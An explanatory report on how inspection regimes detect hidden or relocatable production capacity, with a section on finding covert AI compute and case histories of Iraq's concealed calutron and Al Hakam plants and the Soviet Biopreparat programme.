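# Detecting concealed or relocatable large-scale production capacity under inspection regimes

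## What inspectors check and how production capacity can escape them

An inspection regime is a set of agreed rules under which outside inspectors check that a state complies with a limit or a ban. Such regimes exist for nuclear material and chemical weapons, and states have also used them to hold each other to limits on missiles. Inspectors look for the forbidden items themselves, such as stocks of warheads or gas, and for production capacity, meaning the plants and equipment that could make more. A state that gives up its stock but hides a working plant can rebuild the stock later, so much of the inspection effort goes into plants.

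Most inspection regimes start with a declaration, in which the state lists the facilities and materials that the agreement covers. Inspectors compare this list with what they find on the ground. A facility that the state has listed and opened to inspection is a declared site, and one that it has left off the list is an undeclared site. Inspectors who only follow the list will never enter an undeclared site.

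The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, does most of its work through routine visits. In 2025 it made nearly 3,000 verifications in the field across 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The cameras and seals cover the time between visits. An inspector who finds a seal unbroken can infer that nobody has opened the container since the last visit. Inspectors also draw up a material balance, which compares what a state produced or imported with what they can locate, to find how much is unaccounted for.

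In *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) distinguishes the IAEA's checks inside a single state from the checks that partners in arms control treaties make on each other. Checks between partners can be very intrusive, as they were under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, or entirely remote, as with the sensor network that detects nuclear tests. Panda also holds that politics has been the main obstacle to verification and technology a lesser one. Most of the discussion below is nevertheless technical.

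Routine inspections go to declared sites. Some treaties also allow challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits made at another party's request and not limited to declared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any member request an inspection of any facility or location in another member's territory. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research institute in Monterey, points out that this includes undeclared facilities. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its point of entry. The treaty's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote to do so within 12 hours because they find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state takes part in that decision.

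The inspected state may shield sensitive installations unrelated to the treaty, and it may propose other ways to show compliance instead of giving full access. The 12-hour notice period leaves it very little time to empty a large factory but plenty of time to drive a truck away.

A member that requests a challenge inspection must supply the information behind its suspicion. This information can come from national technical means, which are a state's own tools for monitoring another state without entering its territory, such as satellites and signals interception. International inspectors use similar material. The IAEA acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025, according to Xinhua, and it accepts information that one state volunteers about another.

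### Correct and complete declarations

A state's declaration is correct if everything on it is as described, and complete if nothing is missing from it. Inspectors test correctness by going through a finite list with counters and scales. To test completeness, they have to consider everything in the country that is not on the list, and a clean result at a declared site is weak evidence about the rest of the country.

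The safeguards glossary of the IAEA (2022) sets out three objectives for states under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard agreement that covers all of a state's peaceful nuclear activities:

- to detect any diversion of declared material from declared sites;
- to detect any undeclared production or processing at declared sites;
- to detect any undeclared material or activity in the state as a whole.

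Inspectors can pursue the first two by visiting places they already know. The last is the problem of completeness, which the IAEA in practice largely left alone for about two decades. Iraq before 1991 became the standard example of an incomplete declaration, and in 1993 the IAEA began reforms that led to the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. States can adopt this protocol on top of their basic agreement, and it gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The IAEA (2013) has since told its governing board that it has the right and the obligation to verify that declarations are complete as well as correct.

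Inspectors use the extra access sparingly. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* records 3,011 field verifications that year, of which 183, or about 6%, were visits of the kind that the protocol allows on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' in some cases. The figure is old, but it suggests that inspectors mostly return to familiar places.

When the IAEA is satisfied on all three objectives, it draws the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful activities. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* describes this finding as a judgement that the state's declarations are correct and complete. The IAEA can then consider fewer inspections at the less sensitive stages of the state's nuclear industry. For 2024, it drew the broader conclusion for 75 states, about 41% of the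 182 with comprehensive agreements in force. For another 61 states that had adopted the protocol, its conclusion covered only declared material. Most of the remaining states lack the protocol, without which the IAEA does not draw the broader conclusion. The absence of this conclusion is therefore not a sign of guilt, and often means only that the IAEA has not yet been able to look widely enough.

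Even the broader conclusion rests on the IAEA having found no indication of undeclared activity, so it is only as reliable as the search behind it. The IAEA speaks of "credible assurances" and says that absolute assurance is impossible. Inspected states also face a problem, because even an honest state that opens every listed site cannot show that the list is complete. UNMOVIC, the UN commission that inspected Iraq in 2002 and 2003, concluded in *Observations and Lessons Learned* that asking a country to prove it has nothing left would lead to unending inspections.

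### Moving, duplicating and disguising

Cheating at a declared site tends to be small-scale and intricate. The IAEA lists falsified records, dummy fuel assemblies, and material borrowed from another facility for the duration of an inspection. To hide a whole plant, a state can move it, duplicate it or disguise it as something else. Each method leaves a signature, meaning an outward trace of the activity, such as heat, power demand, traffic, particles or construction work.

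Relocatable capacity is production equipment that a state can move between sites faster than inspectors can find it. Equipment that takes a month to move is therefore relocatable if inspectors need a year to react, but not if they need a day. The signs of it are mostly vehicles, loading, and the power and water connections that the equipment needs at each site. Some processes also leave particles behind, so inspectors who arrive after the equipment has moved may still find evidence of it. Road and rail transport limit how large the equipment can be.

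A state with redundant capacity keeps spare or duplicate plants, so that production can continue without relocation if one plant is lost or inspected. The state must build, equip and staff everything more than once, and the extra construction and especially the extra purchases can reveal the surplus. If a country imported equipment for three plants and inspectors can locate equipment for only one, the material balance shows a gap even though no one has seen the other two.

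Civilian disguise means presenting a prohibited plant as ordinary industry, or building it inside such industry. It leaves fewer outward signs than other methods of concealment, because the chimneys, lorries and electricity use all look normal for the plant's claimed business. Inspectors can still look for mismatches, such as more power or raw material than the plant's products explain, or guards that the claimed business would not need. They usually have to go inside to be sure, and they need to know the legitimate industry well enough to notice what does not belong.

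A state can combine redundancy and disguise, for example by hiding two small plants inside two real factories. The plants' signatures are then harder to separate from the background.

### A search in numbers

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much moving or duplicating a plant changes the odds of finding it. Suppose one plant is hidden at one of 200 candidate sites. Inspectors visit 20 sites a year and recognise the plant 90% of the time when they visit the right one.

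In any single year, the chance of finding the plant is 20/200 × 0.9, or 9%. If the plant stays put and inspectors never repeat a visit, the yearly chances add up, so the probability of discovery after t years is 0.09 × t, up to the tenth year, when inspectors have seen every site. If the plant moves to a random site between yearly rounds, a site that inspectors cleared last year may hold the plant this year. Each round is then independent of earlier ones, and the probability of discovery after t years is 1 − 0.91^t.

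| Case | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| One plant, fixed | 45% | 90% |
| One plant, moving yearly | 38% | 61% |
| Three fixed plants, at least one found | 83% | 99.9% |
| Three fixed plants, all found | 9% | 73% |

Moving a plant makes little difference at first. The chance of finding it in the first year is the same whether or not it moves, and after five years the gap is only seven percentage points. The gap widens later because inspectors looking for a fixed plant eventually run out of places where it could be. They would need about 25 years to reach a 90% chance of finding a moving one.

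Building several plants instead of one makes inspectors more likely to find at least one but less likely to find them all. If each of three plants independently has a 45% chance of being discovered within five years, inspectors have about an 83% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.55³) and about a 9% chance of finding all three (0.45³). Whether duplication helps the state depends on what happens after the first discovery. It may not be worthwhile if exposing one plant leads to sanctions or war, but if the only response is a protest, the state still has two plants running.

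The model leaves out several factors that matter more than its arithmetic, including advance warning. If the host learns of half the visits in advance and clears the plant out in time, the yearly chance of catching a moving plant falls to 4.5% and the five-year chance drops from 38% to about 21%. Intelligence has a larger effect in the opposite direction. If a satellite image or a defector cut the list from 200 candidates to 40, the same 20 visits a year would have a 45% chance of finding a moving plant in the first year and about a 95% chance within five. A fixed plant would face a 90% chance of discovery within two years. These figures all assume that the plant is somewhere on the list. If it is not, no number of visits to the listed sites will find it, and the inspectors face the completeness problem again, this time with their own list instead of the state's.

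The assumption that plants are discovered independently is also doubtful. Plants in one programme share suppliers, staff and paperwork, so finding one tends to make the next easier to find. The model also counts only discoveries, so it misses the production lost when an undiscovered plant shuts down for fear of a visit. UNMOVIC observed in Iraq that the mere presence of strict on-site inspection could deter prohibited work, and concluded that programmes there could not stay hidden "in their entirety" from an effective system. However, its inspectors had the power to go anywhere at any time, which UNMOVIC thought future regimes were unlikely to copy.

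Random searches are also far too slow. To decide how quickly it must detect a diversion, the IAEA uses estimates of how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into metal weapon components, assuming the necessary plants already exist and work. These estimates run from about a week to a year, depending on the material, while a random search has slightly less than an even chance of finding a plant after five years. Random visits can keep a state nervous, but to find a plant in time, inspectors need a signature or a source that points to where it is.

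### Chips, data centers and power

No inspection regime for AI computing is in force, so nobody has tested any of this on AI. Most proposals for international agreements that would limit the training of the most powerful AI systems rely on controlling the hardware. Training such a system takes many thousands of specialised chips working together, normally in a data center, a building that supplies them with electricity, cooling and network connections. The capacity that could escape inspection is covert compute, AI chips that operate outside an agreement's monitoring.

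*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of such an agreement into keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, tracking new chips into monitored facilities, and finding hidden facilities, which is the problem of completeness. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the last of these to fail first as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks. They point out that without it, a regime monitors only the computing its members choose to disclose.

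Because chips differ widely in speed, estimates usually convert them to a common unit. An H100-equivalent is the AI computing power of one H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. A facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents may hold 10,000 H100s or a smaller number of faster chips.

Chips are small and easy to carry, but a large cluster is hard to conceal because nearly all the electricity it draws turns into heat, which must be removed or the chips fail. Koopmanschap and Barten use a figure of about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 100 chips draw about 100 kilowatts and fit in a 12-metre container, while 10,000 draw 10 megawatts around the clock and need cooling plant that is unusually large for the building. Cooling, networking and power-conversion losses can add to the total. Allowing an extra 50 to 100 percent for them gives 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, or 15 to 20 megawatts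 for the 10,000-chip facility.

The choice of figure changes what an inspector would conclude from an electricity meter. A site that draws 20 megawatts could hold 20,000 H100-equivalents on the lower estimate and 10,000 on the highest. As Koopmanschap and Barten note, progress in hardware lets the same amount of computing fit into smaller facilities, and newer chips do more work per watt, so a given power draw will support more computing each year.

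## Iraq's hidden nuclear and biological plants, 1991 to 1995

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in February 1991, the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Resolution 687, adopted on 3 April, required Iraq to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the plants that made them. The IAEA carried out the nuclear inspections, and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), carried out the rest. UNMOVIC replaced UNSCOM in 1999.

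The inspectors had far broader rights than under ordinary safeguards. According to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq’s proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), an exchange of letters in May 1991 let them visit any location in Iraq, declared or not, without notice. They could also interview staff, copy records, take samples and photograph from the air. Iraq still tried to hide two large production programmes. Its uranium enrichment programme became known within eight weeks of the first inspection, but the purpose of its main biological plant stayed hidden until 1995.

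### Enrichment beside the safeguarded reactors

Before the war, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq twice a year to check two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, estimated that these areas took up little more than a quarter of the site. The press had speculated for years about secret work in Iraq, but the IAEA had no hard information.

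In other buildings at Tuwaitha, Iraqi physicists had been working since 1982 on electromagnetic isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. A machine called a calutron sends a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply, so operators can collect it separately. The United States used calutrons during the Second World War, then switched to cheaper methods.

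Davis and Kay, who both served on the inspection teams, point out in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that safeguards applied to declared nuclear material and not to facilities. An inspector who had checked the reactor fuel therefore had no routine reason to enter the building next door. The IAEA had the authority to call a special inspection, which goes beyond routine visits, but it had never done so, and no member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had asked for one in Iraq or offered the agency evidence.

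Intelligence agencies and independent specialists also missed Iraq's calutrons, which they regarded as obsolete and were not looking for. The necessary materials and electronics were not subject to export controls. Iraq ordered the big iron magnet cores from Europe in a rough form that would not arouse suspicion, then machined them in Iraq. Davis and Kay leave open whether the sheer quantity of these purchases should have alerted someone.

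By 1990 Iraq was installing calutrons at Tarmiya, 45 kilometres north of Baghdad, in a complex that cost an estimated $2 billion to $3 billion. The main building had room for 70 calutrons. Two smaller buildings beside it held 132 one-megawatt transformers, and the site had its own 175-megawatt substation. Eight calutrons were running and 17 more were being assembled when the bombing started. With all 70 working as designed, the plant could have produced enough enriched uranium for one or two bombs a year, although Davis and Kay doubt that anyone can say whether Iraq would have reached that rate. Tarmiya had no air defences or rows of fences to mark it out, because the whole surrounding area was a closed military zone.

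Iraq was also building a backup complex at Ash Sharqat in the north, using the Tarmiya plans. Early in the war, an American aircraft diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building at Tarmiya. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out of it. The coalition concluded that the building was important, noticed identical buildings at Ash Sharqat, and bombed both sites heavily. But it wrongly suspected that Tarmiya was a centrifuge or missile plant.

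### From the first visit to the convoy

On 18 April 1991 Iraq denied having any nuclear material usable in weapons. Nine days later it admitted to some material and facilities that the IAEA had not known about, but it declared no enrichment programme.

The first IAEA team arrived on 14 May and soon located most of the safeguarded reactor fuel, some of which Iraqi staff had buried in pits on farmland during the bombing. At the other Tuwaitha buildings, Iraqi workers had stripped out the equipment, burned records, further damaged some structures after the air raids and covered the traces with rubble from elsewhere. Thorne reports that at Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the team noticed a huge electrical load and many identical distribution cabinets, neither of which fitted the stated purpose.

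Two leads then came from outside the inspections. While the first team was still in Iraq, a man who said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge calutron project fled the country. Reconnaissance photographs showed that, as soon as the team left, Iraqis had dug up and removed large discs buried outside Tuwaitha. After veterans of the wartime American calutron programme studied the team's pictures of Tarmiya, the site's purpose became much clearer.

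The discs were magnet parts. A complete magnet was about 5.5 metres across and weighed more than 50 tons. The magnets were production capacity that Iraq could move, but only with heavy lorries and lifting gear that were visible from above.

A second team followed the discs to an army barracks at Abu Ghraib on 23 June, but guards refused to let it in. The inspectors photographed boxed material through the fence and heard heavy equipment moving inside. According to the United Nations' *Field Coverage*, the guards turned them away again on 25 June and let them in on 26 June, but by then the site was empty. Until then, inspectors had given at least six hours' notice of every visit.

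On 28 June 1991 inspectors arrived without notice at a military transport compound at Fallujah, west of Baghdad. Guards again refused them entry but let some of the team climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 lorries leaving through the back of the compound. Other inspectors drove some 30 kilometres around the site to catch up with the convoy and photographed all of it. The Iraqi crews had left in such a hurry that parts of the load were uncovered. Someone fired at the photographers, and plain-clothes security men stopped and searched them, but they kept the film. When the UN asked to see the convoy, Iraq lined up a different set of lorries, and the team spent two days documenting that the equipment in the photographs was not on them.

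Under threat of tougher sanctions, Iraq declared its enrichment programmes on 7 July 1991, 54 days after the first team arrived. (Davis and Kay date the admission to May in one passage, but their own sequence of events puts it after the lorry chase.) The declaration also covered nearly 400 tonnes of previously unreported natural uranium. To check whether it was complete, inspectors visited the heavy workshops that had made the calutron parts. According to a United Nations inspection report, they found that the workshops' possible output matched the amount of equipment Iraq had declared. A large surplus of capacity would have suggested that another plant was still missing.

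Iraq continued to deny that it had tried to design a nuclear weapon. On 13 September the IAEA's governing board found it in non-compliance for a second time. Later that month inspectors seized design and personnel records in Baghdad, and Iraqi authorities held the inspectors in a car park from 24 to 28 September to try to get the records back. On 14 October Iraq acknowledged the weapons research. The IAEA told the Security Council that, unless Iraq changed its attitude, a "patient compilation of facts" would continue mission after mission.

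Iraq's concealment continued for years. Iraq did not hand over a 198-page progress report on weapon design until 1995. The IAEA valued the report because it covered a period that the seized documents did not. That year the IAEA also learned of a 1990 crash plan to build a bomb with the safeguarded reactor fuel, the only part of the programme its inspectors had been checking all along.

### A protein plant in the desert

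Iraq built its main biological weapons plant, Al Hakam, between March and December 1988 at a remote desert site 60 kilometres south-west of Baghdad. Foreign builders had exposed the true purpose of its chemical weapons complex at Samarra, so Iraq let no foreign company work on Al Hakam. Other Iraqi organisations signed the purchase contracts.

Iraq tried to buy large fermenters, the vessels used to grow micro-organisms industrially, but the suppliers could not get export licences. Iraq instead moved fermenters from a veterinary laboratory and other equipment from a civilian protein plant to Al Hakam, where production started early in 1989. The coalition did not know what Al Hakam was and never bombed it.

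In April 1991 Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons programme. In a letter of 22 May, it listed Al Hakam as a site for making vaccines or single-cell protein (protein grown from microbes, usually for animal feed). Al Hakam was therefore a declared site throughout, but its stated purpose was false. Before any biological inspectors arrived, Iraqi staff cleaned and repainted the plant, rearranged its equipment, removed its records and prepared a cover story.

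UNSCOM first inspected Al Hakam in September 1991, four months after the letter. UNMOVIC lists what struck the inspectors as odd:

- air-defence units around the perimeter, and bunker-style buildings set far apart;
- very fast construction in an isolated and secretive place;
- equipment brought in from other sites;
- a weak economic case for making protein or biopesticide there.

A laboratory found no trace of biological agents in several samples from the equipment, which counted against the experts' suspicion. The plant also had very little biological containment (the sealing and filtering that protects workers from what they grow), and the experts assumed that nobody would handle dangerous organisms there. Iraq later explained that it had accepted a moderate risk.

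The team disagreed about what it had seen. It reported "absolutely no evidence" that Al Hakam had taken part in a weapons programme in the executive summary of its report, but called the facility "highly suspicious" in its debriefing report. UNMOVIC notes that the statements are logically compatible but suggests that the first strongly influenced UNSCOM's next steps. UNSCOM was also short of resources, and known chemical weapons and missiles seemed more pressing. It made one limited visit to Al Hakam in 1992 and another in 1993, and began regular monitoring there in 1994. That June, the United Nations (1994) reported that the Commission's work now consisted essentially of monitoring.

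Although Iraqi staff had been able to scrub the fermenters, investigators made progress by tracing the plant's supplies through foreign sales records, which the staff could not alter. Bacteria grow in a nutrient mixture called growth medium, and each batch uses some up. Hospitals and vaccine makers buy it too, but inspectors can estimate how much these buyers need. UNSCOM drew up a material balance for the imported medium and found a gap that Iraq could not explain.

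In July 1995, under pressure over this balance and other evidence, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents in bulk at Al Hakam. In August, Hussein Kamel, the president's son-in-law, defected to Jordan. He had directed Iraq's military industries and, through them, the research centre that ran the biological programme. Weapons documents were found at his chicken farm, and Iraq then admitted that two civilian plants had also produced agents and that it had filled 25 missile warheads and 157 bombs. It claimed to have destroyed all of these weapons in 1991.

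Iraq demolished all of Al Hakam under UN supervision in 1996. That year, inspectors also found raised levels of anthrax spores in the site's dumps, which nobody had sampled before Iraq pointed them out.

| | Calutron programme | Al Hakam |
|---|---|---|
| Work begins | 1982 | March 1988 |
| First inspection of the main plant | May 1991 | September 1991 |
| Iraq admits the purpose | 7 July 1991 | July 1995 |
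| Total time concealed | About 9 years | About 7 years |
| Time concealed after that first inspection | Under 2 months | About 3 years 10 months |
| Destruction | From October 1991 | 1996 |

Access rights were much the same in both cases, so they do not explain why Al Hakam's purpose stayed hidden longer than the calutrons. The calutrons were enormous and had no innocent use on that scale, and a defector and satellite photographs pointed to them. At Al Hakam, every piece of equipment could have belonged to a civilian factory. Governments gave UNSCOM the names of suspected biological sites, but none of the sites it inspected on those tips had been involved, and Al Hakam was not among them.

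### The vaccine plant that inspectors cleared

A foreign company built one of the two civilian plants, at Al Dawrah in the suburbs of Baghdad, to make vaccine against foot-and-mouth disease. In 1990 the weapons programme took it over, stopped vaccine production, put up a few partitions and made botulinum toxin there. Inspectors who visited between September 1991 and 1995 recognised that the plant was capable of such work, but judged it legitimate because they saw no change from the original design.

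Al Dawrah's civilian cover was especially effective because the plant was in fact civilian before and after a few months of misuse. UNMOVIC concedes that the few available clues were hardly clear signatures, but it identifies missed opportunities. Inspectors did not question the staff, who must have noticed the new walls and the new paymaster. Nobody obtained the production logbook or sampled the equipment before Iraq's declaration. Comparing the plant with Al Hakam would also have helped. Inspectors had explained away several of Al Hakam's features as typical of Iraq, yet Al Dawrah, another Iraqi biological plant, had no special security or military layout.

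### What the inspectors concluded

The fullest account of these inspections is UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), which leaves out the nuclear programme and many sensitive details. Its chapter on lessons gives the inspectors' own views, including their views of their mistakes.

According to the inspectors, all biological production equipment has legitimate uses, and no feature of it points unambiguously to weapons. UNMOVIC therefore recommends visiting every capable plant quickly and sampling it extensively, even without suspicion, to look for brief conversions like the one at Al Dawrah. It also recommends that the team include someone who has worked in the industry concerned. The early biological teams consisted of weapons specialists, who knew what a well-run weapons laboratory looked like but had no hands-on experience of making protein. UNMOVIC further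 recommends keeping samples for at least ten years, since later methods may find what earlier ones missed, and reporting in fixed grades of confidence, so that strong suspicions are not left out of summaries for lack of proof.

Iraq expected inspectors to take samples and decontaminated its sites. A state with newer equipment, such as disposable production systems, may leave even less evidence behind. UNMOVIC advises inspectors to combine sampling with interviews, financial and purchasing records, and information about who works for whom.

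UNMOVIC is cautious about applying the lessons from Iraq elsewhere. The inspections followed a military defeat, and the Security Council backed them with sanctions and the threat of force. Even then, they worked well only while the Council's permanent members agreed. Two former UNSCOM chief inspectors likewise told Smithson, in *Annotation for Germ Gambits*, the notes to her book on the biological inspections, that they thought it very unlikely an ordinary arms control regime would use challenge inspections as often or back them with force. The technical lessons, on sampling and staffing, should apply elsewhere more readily than those that depended on Iraq's weakness.

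### Did inspection fail?

Davis and Kay describe the calutron programme as a serious failure of international safeguards, because it reached industrial scale undetected in a country that the IAEA inspected twice a year. That judgement is hard to dispute for the years before 1991, though the IAEA's inspectors were doing the job that member states had given them.

Criticism of the inspections after 1991 rests mainly on the biological programme. Although UNSCOM had the right to go anywhere, it took almost four years to establish what Al Hakam was. It missed two civilian sites, Al Dawrah and Al Fudaliyah, altogether. In October 1991, UN chemical inspectors supervised the destruction of dozens of empty bombs made for biological agents, mistakenly believing they were chemical bombs.

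The order of events supports the view that inspectors' persistence and supplier records exposed Al Hakam. Iraq admitted bulk production in July 1995 and Kamel defected in August, so accounts that credit him with exposing the plant have the sequence wrong. Iraq disclosed the two civilian plants and the filled weapons only after he had left, so persistence and supplier records were not enough to expose those. Supplier records also depend on the cooperation of the suppliers' home governments. CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological weapons, quotes a 1994 UN report on how hard it was to get those governments to corroborate Iraq's purchases for its chemical programme.

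A better argument for the inspections is that they seem to have deterred production. UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq resumed biological weapons work after 1991, and Kamel and other senior Iraqis told inspectors that their presence had been a deterrent. UNMOVIC has an interest in this conclusion, but the history of Iraq's missile programme is close to a test of it. Iraq secretly pursued some banned missile projects in 1992 and 1993, stopped them once monitoring was fully running, and resumed banned missile work between 1999 and 2002, when there were no inspectors in the country. Iraq thus preserved the plant at Al Hakam by concealing it, but was apparently deterred from using it to make weapons.

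The inspections were much worse at establishing what Iraq had done in the past. Iraq had destroyed weapons and the related paperwork in 1991 without witnesses, so inspectors could never fully account for its weapons and materials. By March 2003 they had accounted for 128 of the 157 bombs. The remaining gaps, which UNMOVIC calls a "residue of uncertainty", left room for later allegations, such as the claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories. The nuclear account was more complete. According to Dillon (2002), in *L'AIEA en Iraq*, the IAEA reported in October 1997 that it had a coherent picture of the programme and no indication that Iraq had made a weapon or kept the physical means to do so.

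### New tools for the IAEA

The IAEA drew its lessons mainly from Tuwaitha, where a secret programme had shared a site with safeguarded reactors. One response was environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and laboratories measure the isotopes in the dust, down to single particles. Enrichment changes the proportions of the isotopes, and even a careful operator finds it hard to remove every particle. Samples from Iraq in 1991 had contained traces of uranium that its declared activities could not explain. The IAEA made the method a regular part of its inspections from 1996. It works better for uranium than for biological agents, which operators can kill and wash away.

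The Model Additional Protocol of 1997 requires states that adopt it to describe every building on a nuclear site, and inspectors already there can ask to enter any of them at two hours' notice. These states must also report nuclear fuel cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of enrichment equipment, including electromagnetic separators (calutrons). Under these rules, Iraq would have had to either declare its calutron workshops or lie about buildings that inspectors could enter. A plant at a separate, unlisted location, such as Tarmiya, remains harder to detect because the IAEA still needs a reason to ask about it.

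The IAEA already had special inspections for that situation. The standard safeguards agreements had allowed them for two decades, although they are sometimes listed among the protocol's innovations. In February 1992 the governing board reaffirmed that the IAEA could use them to look for undeclared material. North Korea had declared a small amount of separated plutonium, but the IAEA's analysis of samples did not match the declared history. American satellite images showed two undeclared sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that seemed to hold waste from earlier production. In February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection of both sites.

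North Korea refused the special inspection, saying the sites were military, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April. The Council had threatened Iraq, a defeated country, with further sanctions until Iraq let inspectors in. It put no comparable pressure on North Korea, and the special inspection did not take place.

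## Soviet biological weapons plants built as civilian industry

The inspectors North Korea turned away had a treaty right to ask for access, but the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, gives nobody such a right. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), Britain's draft included on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union dropped it when they negotiated the final text. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

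In late 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of a biological weapons programme that dated from 1928. The programme became illegal when the convention took effect in March 1975 but continued until at least 1992. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly of the 2012 history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, puts the workforce at 65,000. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, as well as a test range on an island in the Aral Sea.

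Most of what outsiders know about the programme comes from people who worked in its civilian half. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that the officers who ran the military half have said nothing about it except to deny that it existed or had an offensive purpose.

Soviet officials had doubts about whether the United States had ended its own programme. It had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but when the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, their conversion to cancer research had hardly begun. He complained that the visit was superficial. A closed laboratory awaiting conversion looks much like one kept in reserve. Soviet weapons scientists later told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had assured them that the American work was continuing. Until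 mid-1971, American agencies had encouraged this belief by passing false reports of a secret programme through a double agent. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials, concludes that the false reports did not affect the Soviet decision.

### A real industry as cover

The civilian half of the programme centred on Biopreparat, which the Soviet government created in 1973. Officially, it belonged to the civilian agency for the microbiological industry. But *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) reports that the Ministry of Defence paid for it and that its head was a lieutenant general. It had about 40 research and production facilities.

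Biopreparat did real civilian work. By the 1980s it was responsible for most of the Soviet Union's biotechnology production, and its staff were split about evenly between developing new weapons and working on cures and antidotes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*. An outsider who checked whether it made vaccines and medicines would have found that it did. Even its managers lacked the clearance to learn about high-level decisions on biological weapons. They learned what they knew about the military half from military scientists, during joint work or in relaxed moments.

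The Soviet Union relied on reserve plants, which it called mobilisation capacity, for wartime production. In peacetime these plants did civilian work or stood partly idle, but were to switch to weapons if a major war with the United States seemed likely. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight, which together could have started producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of the order. Bozheyeva and colleagues count six within Biopreparat, which is consistent with Leitenberg's count if the others belonged to the ministries.

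Because it had plants in reserve, the Soviet Union had less need for a stockpile. Politburo documents show that from November 1986 Soviet leaders discussed destroying the stocks and keeping the rest of the programme, although the destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989. Once it was complete, an inspector could have searched every weapons store in the country and found no biological weapons, even though the plants could still have refilled them.

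### From Sverdlovsk to Stepnogorsk

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a production plant at a military institute in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The wind carried them over part of the city and six villages beyond it, and about 70 people died. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments became more suspicious but organised no joint response. The outbreak left evidence that nobody could remove, but it pointed to a single military compound and revealed nothing about the civilian network.

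The accident also pushed production further into civilian industry. The authorities closed the Sverdlovsk production plant and moved its work to a new one 14 kilometres from Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan. Construction began in 1982 behind Progress, a working civilian biotechnology plant. Key specialists and equipment moved between 1984 and 1987, and the staff grew from 350 in 1984 to about 800 in 1991. The transfer was completed about eight years after the accident, slowly enough that inspectors might have detected it, but no inspectors had rights of access.

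Progress provided the weapons plant with electricity, heat and trained workers, as well as a cover story. An analyst who saw only the site's total power demand could not easily have told how much of it went to weapons work.

The Stepnogorsk plant never ran at full capacity because the war it was built for did not come. In 1989 the Soviet authorities decided to convert some of its production lines to civilian products such as human insulin and to mothball the rest. Either genuine conversion or a better disguise might look like this. Funding ended when the Soviet Union broke up, before anyone had carried out the plan. The US Department of Defense dismantled two of the former production buildings in 2006, according to NTI's *Joint Stock Company Biomedpreparat Engineering Center*.

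### What the defectors changed

David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the later visits, described them in a chapter of *Verification Yearbook 2002*, published by VERTIC, a London research group on treaty verification. He writes that by the mid-1980s American and British intelligence had an impressive catalogue of information suggesting that the Soviet Union had begun an offensive programme after 1975. It did not persuade senior politicians to act.

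In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. (Zilinskas dates the defection to March 1989, but Leitenberg and Kelly put it late in the year.) His account of the nature and scale of the weapons work led President George Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher to confront the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

The American and British governments formally protested in March 1990. Leitenberg counts as many as 15 occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when their leaders, ministers or ambassadors pressed the matter again. Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew of it. He did invite teams from both countries to visit Biopreparat sites.

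A second defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, who later called himself Ken Alibek, reached the United States in 1992. He had run the Stepnogorsk plant and then become a deputy director of Biopreparat, so he knew more of the program than Pasechnik did. He had also taken part in the 1991 visits for the Soviet side, and he confirmed that the hosts had deceived their visitors.

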